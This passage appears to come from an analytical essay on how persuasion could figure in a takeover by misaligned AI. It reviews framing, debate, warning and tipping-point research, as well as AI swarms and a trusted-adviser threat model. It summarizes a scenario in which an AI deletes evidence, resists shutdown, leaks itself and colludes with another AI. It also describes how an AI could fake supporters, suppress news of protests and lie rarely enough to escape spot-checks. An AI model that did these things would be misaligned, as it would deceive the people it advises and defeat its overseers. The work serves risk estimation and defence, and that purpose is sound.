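The argument has a weak point at the start, because an AI system with no position and no money has less to offer than Johnson did. He had little formal power, but he was a senator and the party's leader, and other senators had to deal with him. Binder answers that the system could often use its knowledge to solve people's problems directly, and that people would then come back with more problems and tell it more about themselves. That seems right for systems people already consult, but it's less clear for one that has escaped its developers and is hiding, since anyone who deals with it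 has to trust a stranger.

Competition could limit the danger too. If several AI systems offered deals, each would have to accept a smaller share of the gains, and people might have their own AI to compare the offers. Binder doubts that the systems would stay evenly matched, because a slightly cleverer one would find better deals and could use the proceeds to get further ahead.

The persuasion experiments can't show whether he is right, because the chatbots in them could make arguments but had nothing to trade. A system could do badly in every experiment and still be very good at finding deals.

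### What counts as persuasion

Sources differ on what counts as persuasion. Carlsmith includes deception but lists payment, promises and threats separately. 80,000 Hours puts all of them under one heading, "Persuading or coercing humans". *AI Deception* divides influence into soft power, which works by appeal and prestige, and hard power, which works by coercion and what it calls negative persuasion. A threat therefore counts as hard power there, although it works by changing what someone believes will happen to them and may not require a weapon.

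These choices affect estimates more than one might expect, because a broader definition counts another ability as persuasion and also removes it from the list of substitutes.

Suppose a system needs one particular kind of help. It can try honest argument, deception or payment, and each works with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If it tries all three, its chance of getting the help is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Removing whichever of these methods count as persuasion lowers that chance.

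| What counts as persuasion | Chance of getting help without it | Contribution of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 75% | 12.5 points |
| Honest argument and deception | 50% | 37.5 points |
| Honest argument, deception and payment | 0% | 87.5 points |

Counting deception as persuasion triples persuasion's contribution, although deception works no better than honest argument. Under the narrow definition, a system that loses the ability to argue can still deceive people instead. Under the broader one, it loses both abilities and can only use money.

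The routes may not be independent either. If people would take the money only because they didn't know what the job was for, a system that couldn't deceive anyone couldn't hire anyone. The chance in the second row would then be 0% and the contribution 87.5 points, the same as in the third, even though the definition still doesn't include payment. Most accounts of hidden-purpose work seem to involve people who wouldn't have taken the job had they known its purpose, so the result depends heavily on whether a forecaster counts hiding that purpose as deception.

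Binder's view leads to something like the third row, since he counts a fair deal that someone accepts on good evidence as persuasion. But a system that can't argue, lie or make deals can hardly get anybody to do anything, so an estimate using that definition is close to an estimate of how much a takeover depends on people at all. It is little help in judging whether a model that is better at changing opinions is more dangerous. A company deciding whether to make its model less convincing needs an estimate like the one in the first row. Google DeepMind's study, which let a chatbot use manipulative techniques, is closer to the second row, and a test of the third would have to give the chatbot something to trade.

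## Influence with and without opposition

In most of the persuasion experiments described so far, participants hear from only one side. Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with expert debaters, point out that important decisions typically involve rivals competing to persuade the same people, but each of their volunteers heard from only one persuader.

Suppose a chatbot moves people 10 points towards a policy, and an opponent moves the same people 9 points back. The net shift is 1 point, a tenth of what an experiment with only the first chatbot would measure. If both sides become twice as persuasive, the net shift is 2 points (20 − 18). So when people hear both sides, a persuader's lead over its opponent affects the outcome much more than its absolute skill does.

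The calculation assumes that everyone hears both sides. If only a share *r* of the audience hears the reply, the first chatbot's average effect is 10 − 9*r* points, which is 5.5 points if half of them hear it and 9.1 if one in ten does. Two forecasters who agree about how persuasive AI is could still give estimates of its influence that differ almost tenfold if they disagree about *r*.

An AI system can also sometimes achieve its goal without winning the argument. It has to persuade officials to give it a weapons factory, but leaving them unsure may be enough to keep them from switching it off.

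### Competing messages before chatbots

Political scientists studied opposition long before chatbots, mostly through framing, which means presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault's *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004) describes experiments on government spending for the poor and on whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally. In the spending experiment, some people heard that more spending would help the poor get ahead, some heard that it would raise taxes, and others heard both. A single frame pulled people towards its side, but people who heard both frames tended to choose the answer that fitted the principles they already held.

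Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested more combinations in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They asked adults and college students about limits on urban growth and about an extremist rally, and varied the number, side and strength of the frames people read. Equally strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. A strong frame beat a weak one, and repeating the weak one didn't help much. They concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it.

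In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined the results of 138 framing experiments. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes overall, but small effects in the more realistic studies where frames competed. Its effects on behaviour were negligible.

This is good evidence that experiments with one persuader overstate influence in an open debate. It is weaker evidence about a debate between an AI system and people, because opposing arguments cancel only when the two sides are about equally strong. If AI could find much better arguments than its human opponents, the debate would be more like one between a strong frame and a weak one.

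### Two AIs and one listener

Researchers have run experiments in which two AIs argue opposite sides to the same person, mostly to test whether people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves by judging debates between those systems. They hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two AIs and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one.

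Readers can also calculate from the published figures how often participants with mainstream views changed their answers when an AI argued against them.

| Participant's starting answer | Changed it when a lone AI argued against it | Changed it when two AIs debated it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 13% |
| Wrong | 78% | 43% |

A lone AI arguing for a falsehood talked people out of the right answer more often than not, and an opposing AI prevented most of this. But opposition made it harder for an honest AI to correct people's mistakes. The results for a lone AI are rough because they come from only 76 and 40 sessions.

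Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI made no significant difference. People were choosing between two answers, so even after hearing both sides they did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

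The results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. A company that has AI systems check each other's work can't assume that hearing both sides will make the checkers more accurate.

In both studies, the two debaters were copies of the same model. The results therefore don't show what happens when one side is much more capable than the other, which is the case that matters most if a misaligned system is ahead of its rivals.

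Opposition can also come after the persuasion. Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory, which raised people's belief in it by 13.6 points. They then told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second copy rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending almost 6 points below where it had started. The rebuttal had the advantages that it came at once, it addressed the particular claims each person had heard, and nobody argued against it. If an official has already signed an order, a later correction may change her mind without undoing the order.

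The same researchers found that the debunking chatbot was almost as effective when told to use only accurate arguments. It lowered belief by about 11 points, compared with about 12 or 13 without that instruction. So an honest AI may be able to compete with a lying one, at least when the lying one is defending something false.

The opponent in a debate might also be fake. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which a second AI objected to a persuader's arguments and then accepted them, which moved people toward the persuader's position. An AI system that controlled both sides of a debate could do the same, and the audience would think the debate was fair.

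### Warning people beforehand

A warning could be an easy way to create opposition, because people who know that someone wants to persuade them may argue back in their heads. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well warnings work.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points when they saw no notice and 13.1 points when a label told them they were talking to an AI. The label probably made little difference because at least 98% of participants already knew this. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot moved this group 6.3 points, about half as much.

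*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), published a month later, tested a vaguer warning. The researchers told people only that developers or users can instruct chatbots to persuade, so a chatbot's statements may be biased or selective. Even this warning gave some protection. A general warning is more useful against a misaligned system than a disclosure of its instructions, because the system's real goals may be unknown.

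Other warnings have done little. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory didn't detectably weaken the AI's effect, which was still about 9 points. The researchers estimated a 97% or higher chance that the effect kept at least half its usual strength. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a product with a chatbot's help. They were told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products were labelled as sponsored, but 55.5% of people still picked one of them.

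These results may differ because people care about different things in each case. Someone who learns that a chatbot was instructed to push a policy has reason to doubt that it chose its facts fairly. But a good argument that the moon landing happened is still good when the speaker admits to wanting to persuade, and a shopper may not mind that a decent toaster is sponsored. If so, warnings would work best against one-sided arguments on contested questions. They might do much less against an AI system that gives officials accurate advice for its own reasons.

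### Why opposition might cancel most of the effect

Some people expect a manipulative AI system to face many opponents. Other AI companies would gain customers by exposing it, journalists would investigate, and people could check its claims with a different AI. This is a version of the objection that power is like an efficient market, where rivals quickly spot and block any easy advantage.

Distrust would also grow. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. If people catch a persuader once, they may therefore be less persuaded by anything else it says.

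Developers could also interfere with what their AI systems say. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suspected that companies won't let their systems answer freely on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned. This would reduce the damage if companies could tell which answers the system was slanting. Slanting is easier to detect in an answer to a direct question about AI than in a remark about a politician's adviser.

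All of these defences rely on somebody noticing the persuasion.

### Why there might be little opposition

The post argues that people often won't hear the other side. An AI system that sorts someone's email, finds articles and summarises reports can leave out a counterargument or describe it unfairly. In the framing experiments, by contrast, the researchers made sure that everyone in the two-sided groups got both messages.

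Apparent agreement among sources can also mislead people. In the post's example, it misleads a politician whose several sources all trace back to the same AI system.

Distrust also slows people down. The post predicts that those who check everything an excellent adviser says will lose out to faster rivals who don't. This is a good argument against checking everything, but a weaker one against checking a few important decisions. An official could let an AI system plan her week and still insist on independent advice before firing someone or signing over control of a computer network. However, a clever system might achieve its goals through many small decisions that didn't seem worth checking.

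Even if a second AI system could expose the first, it might not. Two misaligned systems might agree to keep quiet about each other and share the gains. If they were copies of one system with the same goals, they would hardly need an agreement. But any member of a conspiracy could inform on the others for a reward, and humans can back their promises with contracts and courts. That would make collusion risky if humans offered good enough deals and could tell which informers to believe.

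The post lists several possible outcomes if a second system does speak up and the two argue in front of the person they both advise. She might work out who was lying, but she might also stop trusting either system, start trusting one of them far too much, or dismiss the dispute as a typical AI mistake. The debate experiments partly support this pessimism, since people who heard both sides often still got the answer wrong. The post still argues that rival systems could help if governments deliberately placed them to catch each other's lies, and it suggests not giving copies of one system a large shared memory.

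Nobody replies to persuasion they don't know about, but secrecy also seems to weaken the persuasion. In Kalla's eight-week study, a stealthy chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. In the example at the start of this section, an opponent also reduced the persuader's effect to a tenth. A persuader that expects such strong opposition might therefore do about equally well openly or secretly, and one that expects weaker opposition should be open. This comparison relies on a single study.

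### Rival AIs in a scenario

The AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes influence both with and without opposition. It changes *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two close American competitors, having the misaligned Agent-4 fight back when humans try to shut it down, and giving AI persuasion a larger role.

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about Agent-4's misalignment. OpenBrain's competitors merge around a system called Elara-3, which, unlike Agent-4, has the goals its developers intended. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 has already deleted the worst evidence from its records and points to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. The human scientists can't reach a clear verdict.

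Agent-4 makes the evidence inconclusive, but the president has it shut down anyway because he won't run a system that is more likely than not to be misaligned. If the rule had been to keep a system running until someone proved it dangerous, Agent-4 could have stayed in operation on the same test results.

Agent-4 does better with audiences that Elara-3 can't reach as easily. It has secretly helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allied with China's leading AI, Deep-1, later renamed Deep-2. Chinese researchers use that system to help interpret the American test results, and it steers them towards doubting the results. Then Agent-4 leaks itself onto the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance.

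The United States responds by threatening sanctions and offering computing power and access to Elara-3. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, Brazil and India, refuse and start using Agent-4. Most governments turn Agent-4 down, but this matters little to it because it needs only some of them to give it computers and access to weapons. It also helps criminals, so that governments will want its help against crime, and runs tens of thousands of fake accounts with Deep-2. Elara-3 could use similar methods only by breaking the law or lying.

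The two misaligned systems still put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. After an Iranian drone attack on an American data centre fails to start a wider war, they offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and the Americans agree. The AI systems then design Consensus-1, which publicly enforces an arms treaty and secretly enforces the deal.

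At that point the opposition ends. All the systems advise their governments to stick to the treaty, and the official story is that fears about Agent-4 were exaggerated. China's leaders realise too late that their own AI has betrayed them. Elara-3 helps overthrow them and set up a world government led by the United States.

People are much better off than in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, where nearly everyone dies, but most of them are still deceived, and humanity permanently loses three-quarters of what it might have had in space. Elara-3's opposition helps more by making a takeover too risky to attempt than by winning the public argument. Some of that deterrence comes from persuasion, since the president believes the case against Agent-4, but much of it comes from America's greater computing power.

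The better ending is only weak evidence that competition makes people safer, because the scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*. Its main writer says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. If all the leading systems had been misaligned, they might have made a similar deal that left humans no share.

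One reader doubted that the public would react much. The reader thought the leaked memo would be the day's headline, and then people would go back to arguing about other things. In that case there would be opposition, but too few people would be paying attention for it to matter.

### How to tell which condition holds

Researchers could settle part of this with experiments in which a strong model and a much weaker one argue opposite sides to the same person, measuring how far the person's opinion moves. If the weak model cancelled most of the strong one's effect, forecasters should sharply discount the results of experiments with one persuader. If it cancelled hardly any, those results would be a fairly good guide even where many persuaders compete. Letting the listener choose whether to hear the second model would show how much of the cancelling depends on requiring people to hear both sides.

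We'd also need to know how often people hear opposing arguments in ordinary life. Researchers with access to the records of officials and company managers could ask them what share of their important decisions they checked with a source that didn't rely on the same AI system. A high share would support the view that influence will be contested, while a low share would count against it even if dozens of rival systems were on the market.

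Collusion can also be tested. Researchers could secretly instruct one model to mislead a user, give a second model the evidence to expose it, and measure how often the second model does so. They could then check whether that rate falls when the two models can talk privately or when both would gain from silence. Good behaviour would be only modestly reassuring, since models increasingly recognise tests.

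Secret influence is the hardest thing to measure because the only known cases are those that somebody discovered. An organisation could get around this by creating test cases, much as companies send their staff fake scam emails. With the staff's general consent, it could slant an assistant's advice on a harmless subject and measure how long it took anyone to notice.

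## Steady accumulation or tipping points

An AI system that reaches people without much opposition still has to turn many small effects into something it can use. The simplest assumption is that the effects add up linearly, so reaching twice as many people produces twice as many converts. Chen and colleagues assumed this when they estimated how many votes a chatbot campaign could change.

Other changes have a tipping point, beyond which they spread by themselves. An AI system that needed such a change could do 90% of the work of reaching that point and still achieve very little.

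Whether steady accumulation or a tipping point is the better assumption depends on the decision. An official who approves an AI system's request for access to a network relies mostly on her own judgement. But a worker deciding whether to strike, or a soldier deciding whether to join a coup, cares a great deal about how many others will do the same.

### Why average opinion can't predict the outcome

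*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models decisions that depend on how many other people make them. Its main example is a riot. A person's threshold is the share of the crowd that must join before they will. The risk of arrest falls as more people join, so cautious people have high thresholds. A few radicals have a threshold of zero and will riot alone.

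Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. Yet the two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, and no opinion poll would detect the difference.

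A single fake participant would also be enough to restart the stalled riot. The two people with a threshold of 2 would see the instigator and the planted rioter and join, and everyone else would follow.

Granovetter's model works for any set of thresholds. If *r* is the share of people who have joined so far and *F*(*r*) is the share whose threshold is *r* or lower, then

*share who have joined at the next step = F(r)*

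The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) equals *r*, because everyone who would join a crowd of that size already has. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the thresholds are within 10 points of the average. The formula gives roughly these results.

| Average threshold | People who end up rioting |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1 |
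| 24 | 1 |
| 23 | 2 |
| 22 | 3 |
| 21 | 100 |

Persuasion that lowered everyone's threshold by three points, from 25 to 22, would add about two rioters, but lowering it by one more point would add the other 97. A researcher who measured only the first three points and assumed the trend would continue would predict that the next point adds one rioter.

The outcome can change sharply even when the average threshold stays the same. Granovetter kept the average at 25 and varied how widely the thresholds were spread. The number of rioters rose slowly to about six as the standard deviation increased to 12.2 points, and then jumped to nearly 100. A campaign that made some people more willing to act and others less willing by the same amount would have an average effect of zero in an experiment, but it could still start a riot.

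These examples show that a small effect can have a very large result, but not that it usually will. Thresholds near a critical value are a special case, and in most of the table a one-point change does almost nothing. Nobody has measured people's thresholds for obeying an AI system, or for helping to shut one down.

### Experiments with a committed minority

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a small group could overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

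The researchers then added people working for them who always used a new name, whatever their partners did. This committed minority made up 15% to 35% of each group. In the five groups where it was below 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was 25% or more, most of the other participants switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, the new name caught on only in the group with one more committed person.

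A quarter of the group can get the rest to adopt a new name because people judge what is normal from a limited number of encounters. In the researchers' model, each person remembers about 12 recent rounds and uses the name that would have matched the most partners. If 25% of partners use the new name, the chance that it came up in at least 7 of someone's last 12 rounds is about 1 in 70. If 15% use it, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. Each person who switches makes the new name a little more common, so 25% can start a chain of conversions, while 15% converts only a few people, who soon switch back.

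Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold isn't universal. In their model, it rises when people remember more, although it stays well below half. Their experiment could locate the threshold only roughly, because the groups were so small that one person was about 4% of the total, and the largest minority that failed was 21%. Earlier theories had put the threshold anywhere from 10% to 40%.

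The bigger limitation is that the participants didn't care which name won. They were paid to agree with each other, and people have much stronger feelings about who governs them than about what to call a photograph. When the researchers gave the simulated people a bias towards the old name, the minority needed to replace it was only slightly larger, but that bias may not represent loyalty to a country well.

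The members of the minority also never wavered. A volunteer whose opinion moves 10 points after a conversation with a chatbot, and mostly moves back within months, isn't committed in this sense. If an AI system needs a quarter of a population to be committed at the same time, it could lose its early converts before it finds the later ones. It could avoid this problem by using fake people, because they would never change their minds.

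### The 3.5% rule

Activists often quote a much lower threshold, 3.5% of the population. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist, and Maria Stephan built a database of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's largest event.

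In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth calls the rule a tendency, not a law. Bahrain's 2011–2014 movement failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) lists Brunei as another exception. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5% participation, so the figure isn't a minimum either.

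The 3.5% figure may not be a tipping point. A movement that can put 3.5% of a country on the streets usually has many more supporters at home, good organisers and years of preparation, and any of these could be why it wins. Chenoweth also warns, in a passage quoted by the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people deliberately aim for it. Nearly all the movements in the data organised before anyone had heard of the number.

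The 3.5% figure is hard to use in a takeover estimate. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5% to 40% for the critical share in published studies, but the figures in that range don't all measure the same thing. The 3.5% counts people at a single demonstration, who have many sympathisers behind them, whereas Centola's 25% counts everyone who actively supports the change. If an AI system paid 12 million Americans, about 3.5% of the population, to attend a march, it would have a large enough crowd but not the sympathisers.

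### People who hide their views

Revolutions often surprise even the people who lead them. Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah of Iran would survive the protests, and the Shah fled the following January. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's revolution, which began within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) uses these cases in *Sparks and prairie fires* to argue that people who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak.

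In his model, each person weighs the rewards of siding with the stronger party against the discomfort of hiding their real opinion. Everyone's choice depends on how many people they expect to support the opposition. Kuran works through several imaginary countries where the government seems to have everyone's support:

- In one, no change in expectations could start a revolution, because too few people would join even if they thought the opposition was strong.
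- In another, people must come to believe that more than 50% support the opposition. If they do, its real support rises to 80%.
- In a third, the opposition can offer its supporters more. A belief that just over 20% support it is enough, and then everybody joins.

An outside observer would see the same thing in all three countries, which is complete loyalty.

In Kuran's model, a change in people's private opinions can make a revolution possible but can't start it, because each person still thinks it is dangerous to act alone. A sudden change in what people believe about each other can start it, as it did for Yeltsin's supporters in Moscow in 1991.

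Persuasion experiments mostly measure private opinions. If Kuran is right, an AI system could shift opinions by 10 points across a country with no visible result until some small event revealed how many people agreed. The absence of visible effects would then be weak evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work. This argument doesn't apply to the AI advertisements of the 2026 midterms, though, because people vote in secret and have little reason to hide their views when they do.

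### Swarms that fake a majority

If beliefs about other people matter this much, faking other people could be more effective than arguing with real ones. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, makes this case. Its 22 authors include Nick Bostrom, who put social manipulation on his list of superpowers in 2014. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

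The swarm's main advantage is that it can look like a crowd of unconnected people. Schroeder and colleagues argue that what people's peers seem to think changes their opinions more than evidence does. Agents could therefore join many separate communities, learn each one's slang, and make the same idea seem popular in all of them. They wouldn't need to be influential, because mobilisation often starts at the edges of a social network. Schroeder and colleagues cite Centola's experiment to support their claim that swarms might tip norms into action.

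A swarm might not be big enough to reach a 25% tipping point, which would take one fake member for every three real ones. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* (Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst) cites a Russia-linked operation with 968 fake accounts on X, which the US Department of Justice disrupted in 2024. That would be a quarter of a forum with about 3,900 members, but a negligible share of X. Tipping a country with 100 million adults online would take about 33 million fake accounts, unless the change could spread from one small community to the next.

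Swarms may also be some way off. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components, such as memory and adaptive planning, already exist, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. Schroeder and colleagues present most of the harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond.

Their paper mentions tipping points but doesn't model one. It doesn't estimate how many agents would be enough, how fast a change would spread or how often an attempt would fail. Published takeover estimates don't model tipping points either. Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities, none of which depends on a critical share of the population. In *AI 2027*, officials trust Agent-5, and the outcome doesn't depend on a mass movement. Davidson comes closest when he describes Singh's theory that soldiers join whichever side they think is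 winning. He uses this cascade to explain how coups work, but doesn't estimate what share of soldiers an AI system would have to convince.

Leaving cascades out of an estimate could bias it in either direction. If a takeover required passing a tipping point, a linear estimate would overstate the influence of a weak persuader and understate the influence of one strong enough to pass it.

### Tipping other AI systems

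An AI system may be able to tip a population of AI agents more easily than a population of people. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes groups of language models that settled on shared names, much like Centola's volunteers. When a committed minority of agents reached a critical size, the whole group adopted the minority's name. The critical size depended on which name the group was giving up, because the models preferred some names to others. Groups of one Llama model were so biased against one name that they abandoned it without any committed agents.

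*Indirect tipping* (2026) treats tipping as a possible way to attack groups of AI agents. It looks for the smallest committed group that can overturn a convention, and tests whether such a group could use another convention as a stepping stone to the one it wants.

This could matter for takeover if companies let many agents work together and check each other, because a few misaligned agents might change how the rest behave without having to persuade the humans in charge. But agreeing on a name is very different from agreeing to hide evidence from an employer. A model might readily copy its neighbours' choice of name because nothing in its training discourages it.

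### Starting a cascade on purpose

Kuran's historical examples suggest that cascades are very hard to plan. If Lenin and Khomeini couldn't tell that their countries were ready for revolution, an AI system might not be able to either.

Chance also has a large effect on whether a crowd riots. Granovetter imagines a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 and crowds of 100 gather at random. A crowd with exactly one person at each threshold would always riot. But 37% of random crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, although they all come from the same city.

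The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, models a group that tries to start a revolution by using violence to make people think that hatred of the government is widespread. The model has two possible equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Revolution may happen in one and never happens in the other, so a group that is good at changing expectations may still fail.

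An AI system would have some advantages over these revolutionaries. It could try in many places, much as it could back many would-be leaders, and one success might be enough. An AI system that talked privately with millions of people might also know what they were hiding from each other, which neither the Shah nor Khomeini did. Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking recently found that campaigns with few participants can set off a cascade of defections if they choose the right targets.

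But each failed attempt would also give humans another chance to discover the AI system and switch it off.

### Cascades against the AI

A movement to shut down an AI system could tip as well. Granovetter describes a "reverse bandwagon", in which a few people leave a riot, which makes it less attractive to others, and the crowd shrinks until little is left. An AI system's support would be especially vulnerable to this if it had been built on fake supporters. If investigators exposed the fakes, people would lower their estimate of how many others agreed, and the real supporters might leave too.

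The danger remains after a group wins power. Kuran thinks this is a major reason why revolutionary governments start repressing people so quickly, including some who risked their lives for the revolution. The new leaders remember how suddenly the old regime lost its support. An AI system that ruled people who only pretended to accept it would face the same danger for as long as it depended on their work.

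An AI system would also have a good defence, because a cascade is often easier to stop than to start. In the crowd where all 100 people riot, it would only need to make one cautious person slightly more cautious for the other 98 to stay out. More generally, it could hide news of protests or fill discussions with fake people who seemed content, so that everyone who wanted to resist thought they were alone. This would probably be the most useful kind of mass persuasion for a takeover that needs people to stay passive, and it wouldn't require anyone to like the AI system.

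### Diminishing returns

Effects could also grow more slowly than the number of people or messages, without reaching a tipping point. There is little evidence about this. The best example in the swarm paper is Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users accounted for about 70% of the exposure to its posts. Doubling the number of posts would mostly have shown more of them to the same people. Researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

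Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome some of the limits on that operation, which relied on human workers. AI agents could identify communities they weren't reaching and write new messages for them. But the people an operation reaches last are likely to be the least interested. If a chatbot persuades 1 in 20 of the first million people and 1 in 100 of the second million, doubling its reach raises the number of converts from 50,000 to 60,000.

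Visible support may also become less convincing as it gets easier to produce. Chenoweth thinks this has already happened to street protests. Social media makes it easy to gather thousands of people, so a large demonstration no longer conveys the same urgency. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen from a high of 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010, although Chenoweth also blames better-prepared governments and fewer defections by security forces.

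If anyone could fake a million supporters, people might stop treating online support as evidence of anything. A swarm would then have trouble starting a cascade, but so would real people trying to warn each other about an AI system.

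## Persuading the public or persuading a few decision-makers

An AI system that was very bad at persuading large numbers of people, as in elections, revolutions and online swarms, might still persuade one president or chief executive to make a particular decision. Forecasters studying the same system can therefore reach opposite conclusions if some are thinking of the public and others of a few decision-makers.

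Persuading millions of people can have less effect than persuading one official. Suppose a campaign chatbot talks to 100 million voters and switches 5% of them, or five million people, to the party that is behind. If the election was heading for 60–40, the result becomes 55–45 and the same party wins. Now suppose an official can decide by herself whether an AI system runs on a military network, and her AI assistant has a 20% chance of persuading her to allow it. The chatbot couldn't get the system access by persuading voters, because they don't make that decision.

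In an election heading for a 52–48 result, the chatbot would change the winner, and the new government might replace the official. An estimate of takeover risk therefore depends on how close the public's decision is and whether the public has any say in the decisions a takeover requires.

### An adviser who is nearly always right

In Cody Rushing's January 2026 post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an AI system turns a politician against his longtime adviser. The politician asks for help, gets excellent advice and comes to rely on it. By then it is in his interest to believe the system, and the outcome depends on whether he notices the one piece of bad advice. Rushing thinks people are wrong to imagine AI persuasion as a salesman making a pitch.

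The post lists things that make people believe a claim, including the source's track record, the opinions of colleagues and authorities, how often someone hears the claim, whether believing it benefits them, how well it fits what they already think, and the evidence. A very capable AI adviser would have an advantage on nearly all of these. It has usually been right, the politician's colleagues consult it too, and it knows what sort of evidence has convinced him before. Most of these advantages don't depend on whether a particular claim is true, so the trust the system earns with good advice also helps it when it lies. A person's own habit of checking is the hardest thing for it to exploit, but Rushing expects most officials not to check.

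The system may not have to lie much, because it also decides what the politician sees. Rushing tentatively suggests that highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest would often be enough, though the post doesn't argue for this at length.

An AI system that needs to mislead an official about only one decision is much less likely to be caught than one that has to mislead her all year. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an assistant gives her 1,000 pieces of advice a year and she checks 50 of them at random. If one is a lie, there is a 5% chance that she checks it. If 20 are lies, the chance that she checks at least one rises to about 64%.

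If an AI would persuade officials by acting as a trusted adviser, effect sizes from experiments measure the wrong thing. They show how far a stranger's opinion moves after a short argument, but an adviser's influence depends on how often the official acts on its advice without checking. If she does that 90% of the time, a false recommendation that looks like the others has about a 90% chance of working, even if the same system could move her opinion only a few points in a debate. The chance would be lower for a request that looked unusual, such as one to give the system control of a network.

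Rushing's argument is about systems much more capable than today's, which outperform humans at every task people can do remotely and make AI research 100 times faster. Rushing also assumes that the systems are trying hard to make people believe false things, that training hasn't stopped them, and that different systems cooperate. Rushing chose these pessimistic conditions deliberately. The argument is a good reason to expect such systems to be persuasive if they exist, but it can't be used to estimate how likely they are to exist.

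### Are human advisers a fair comparison?

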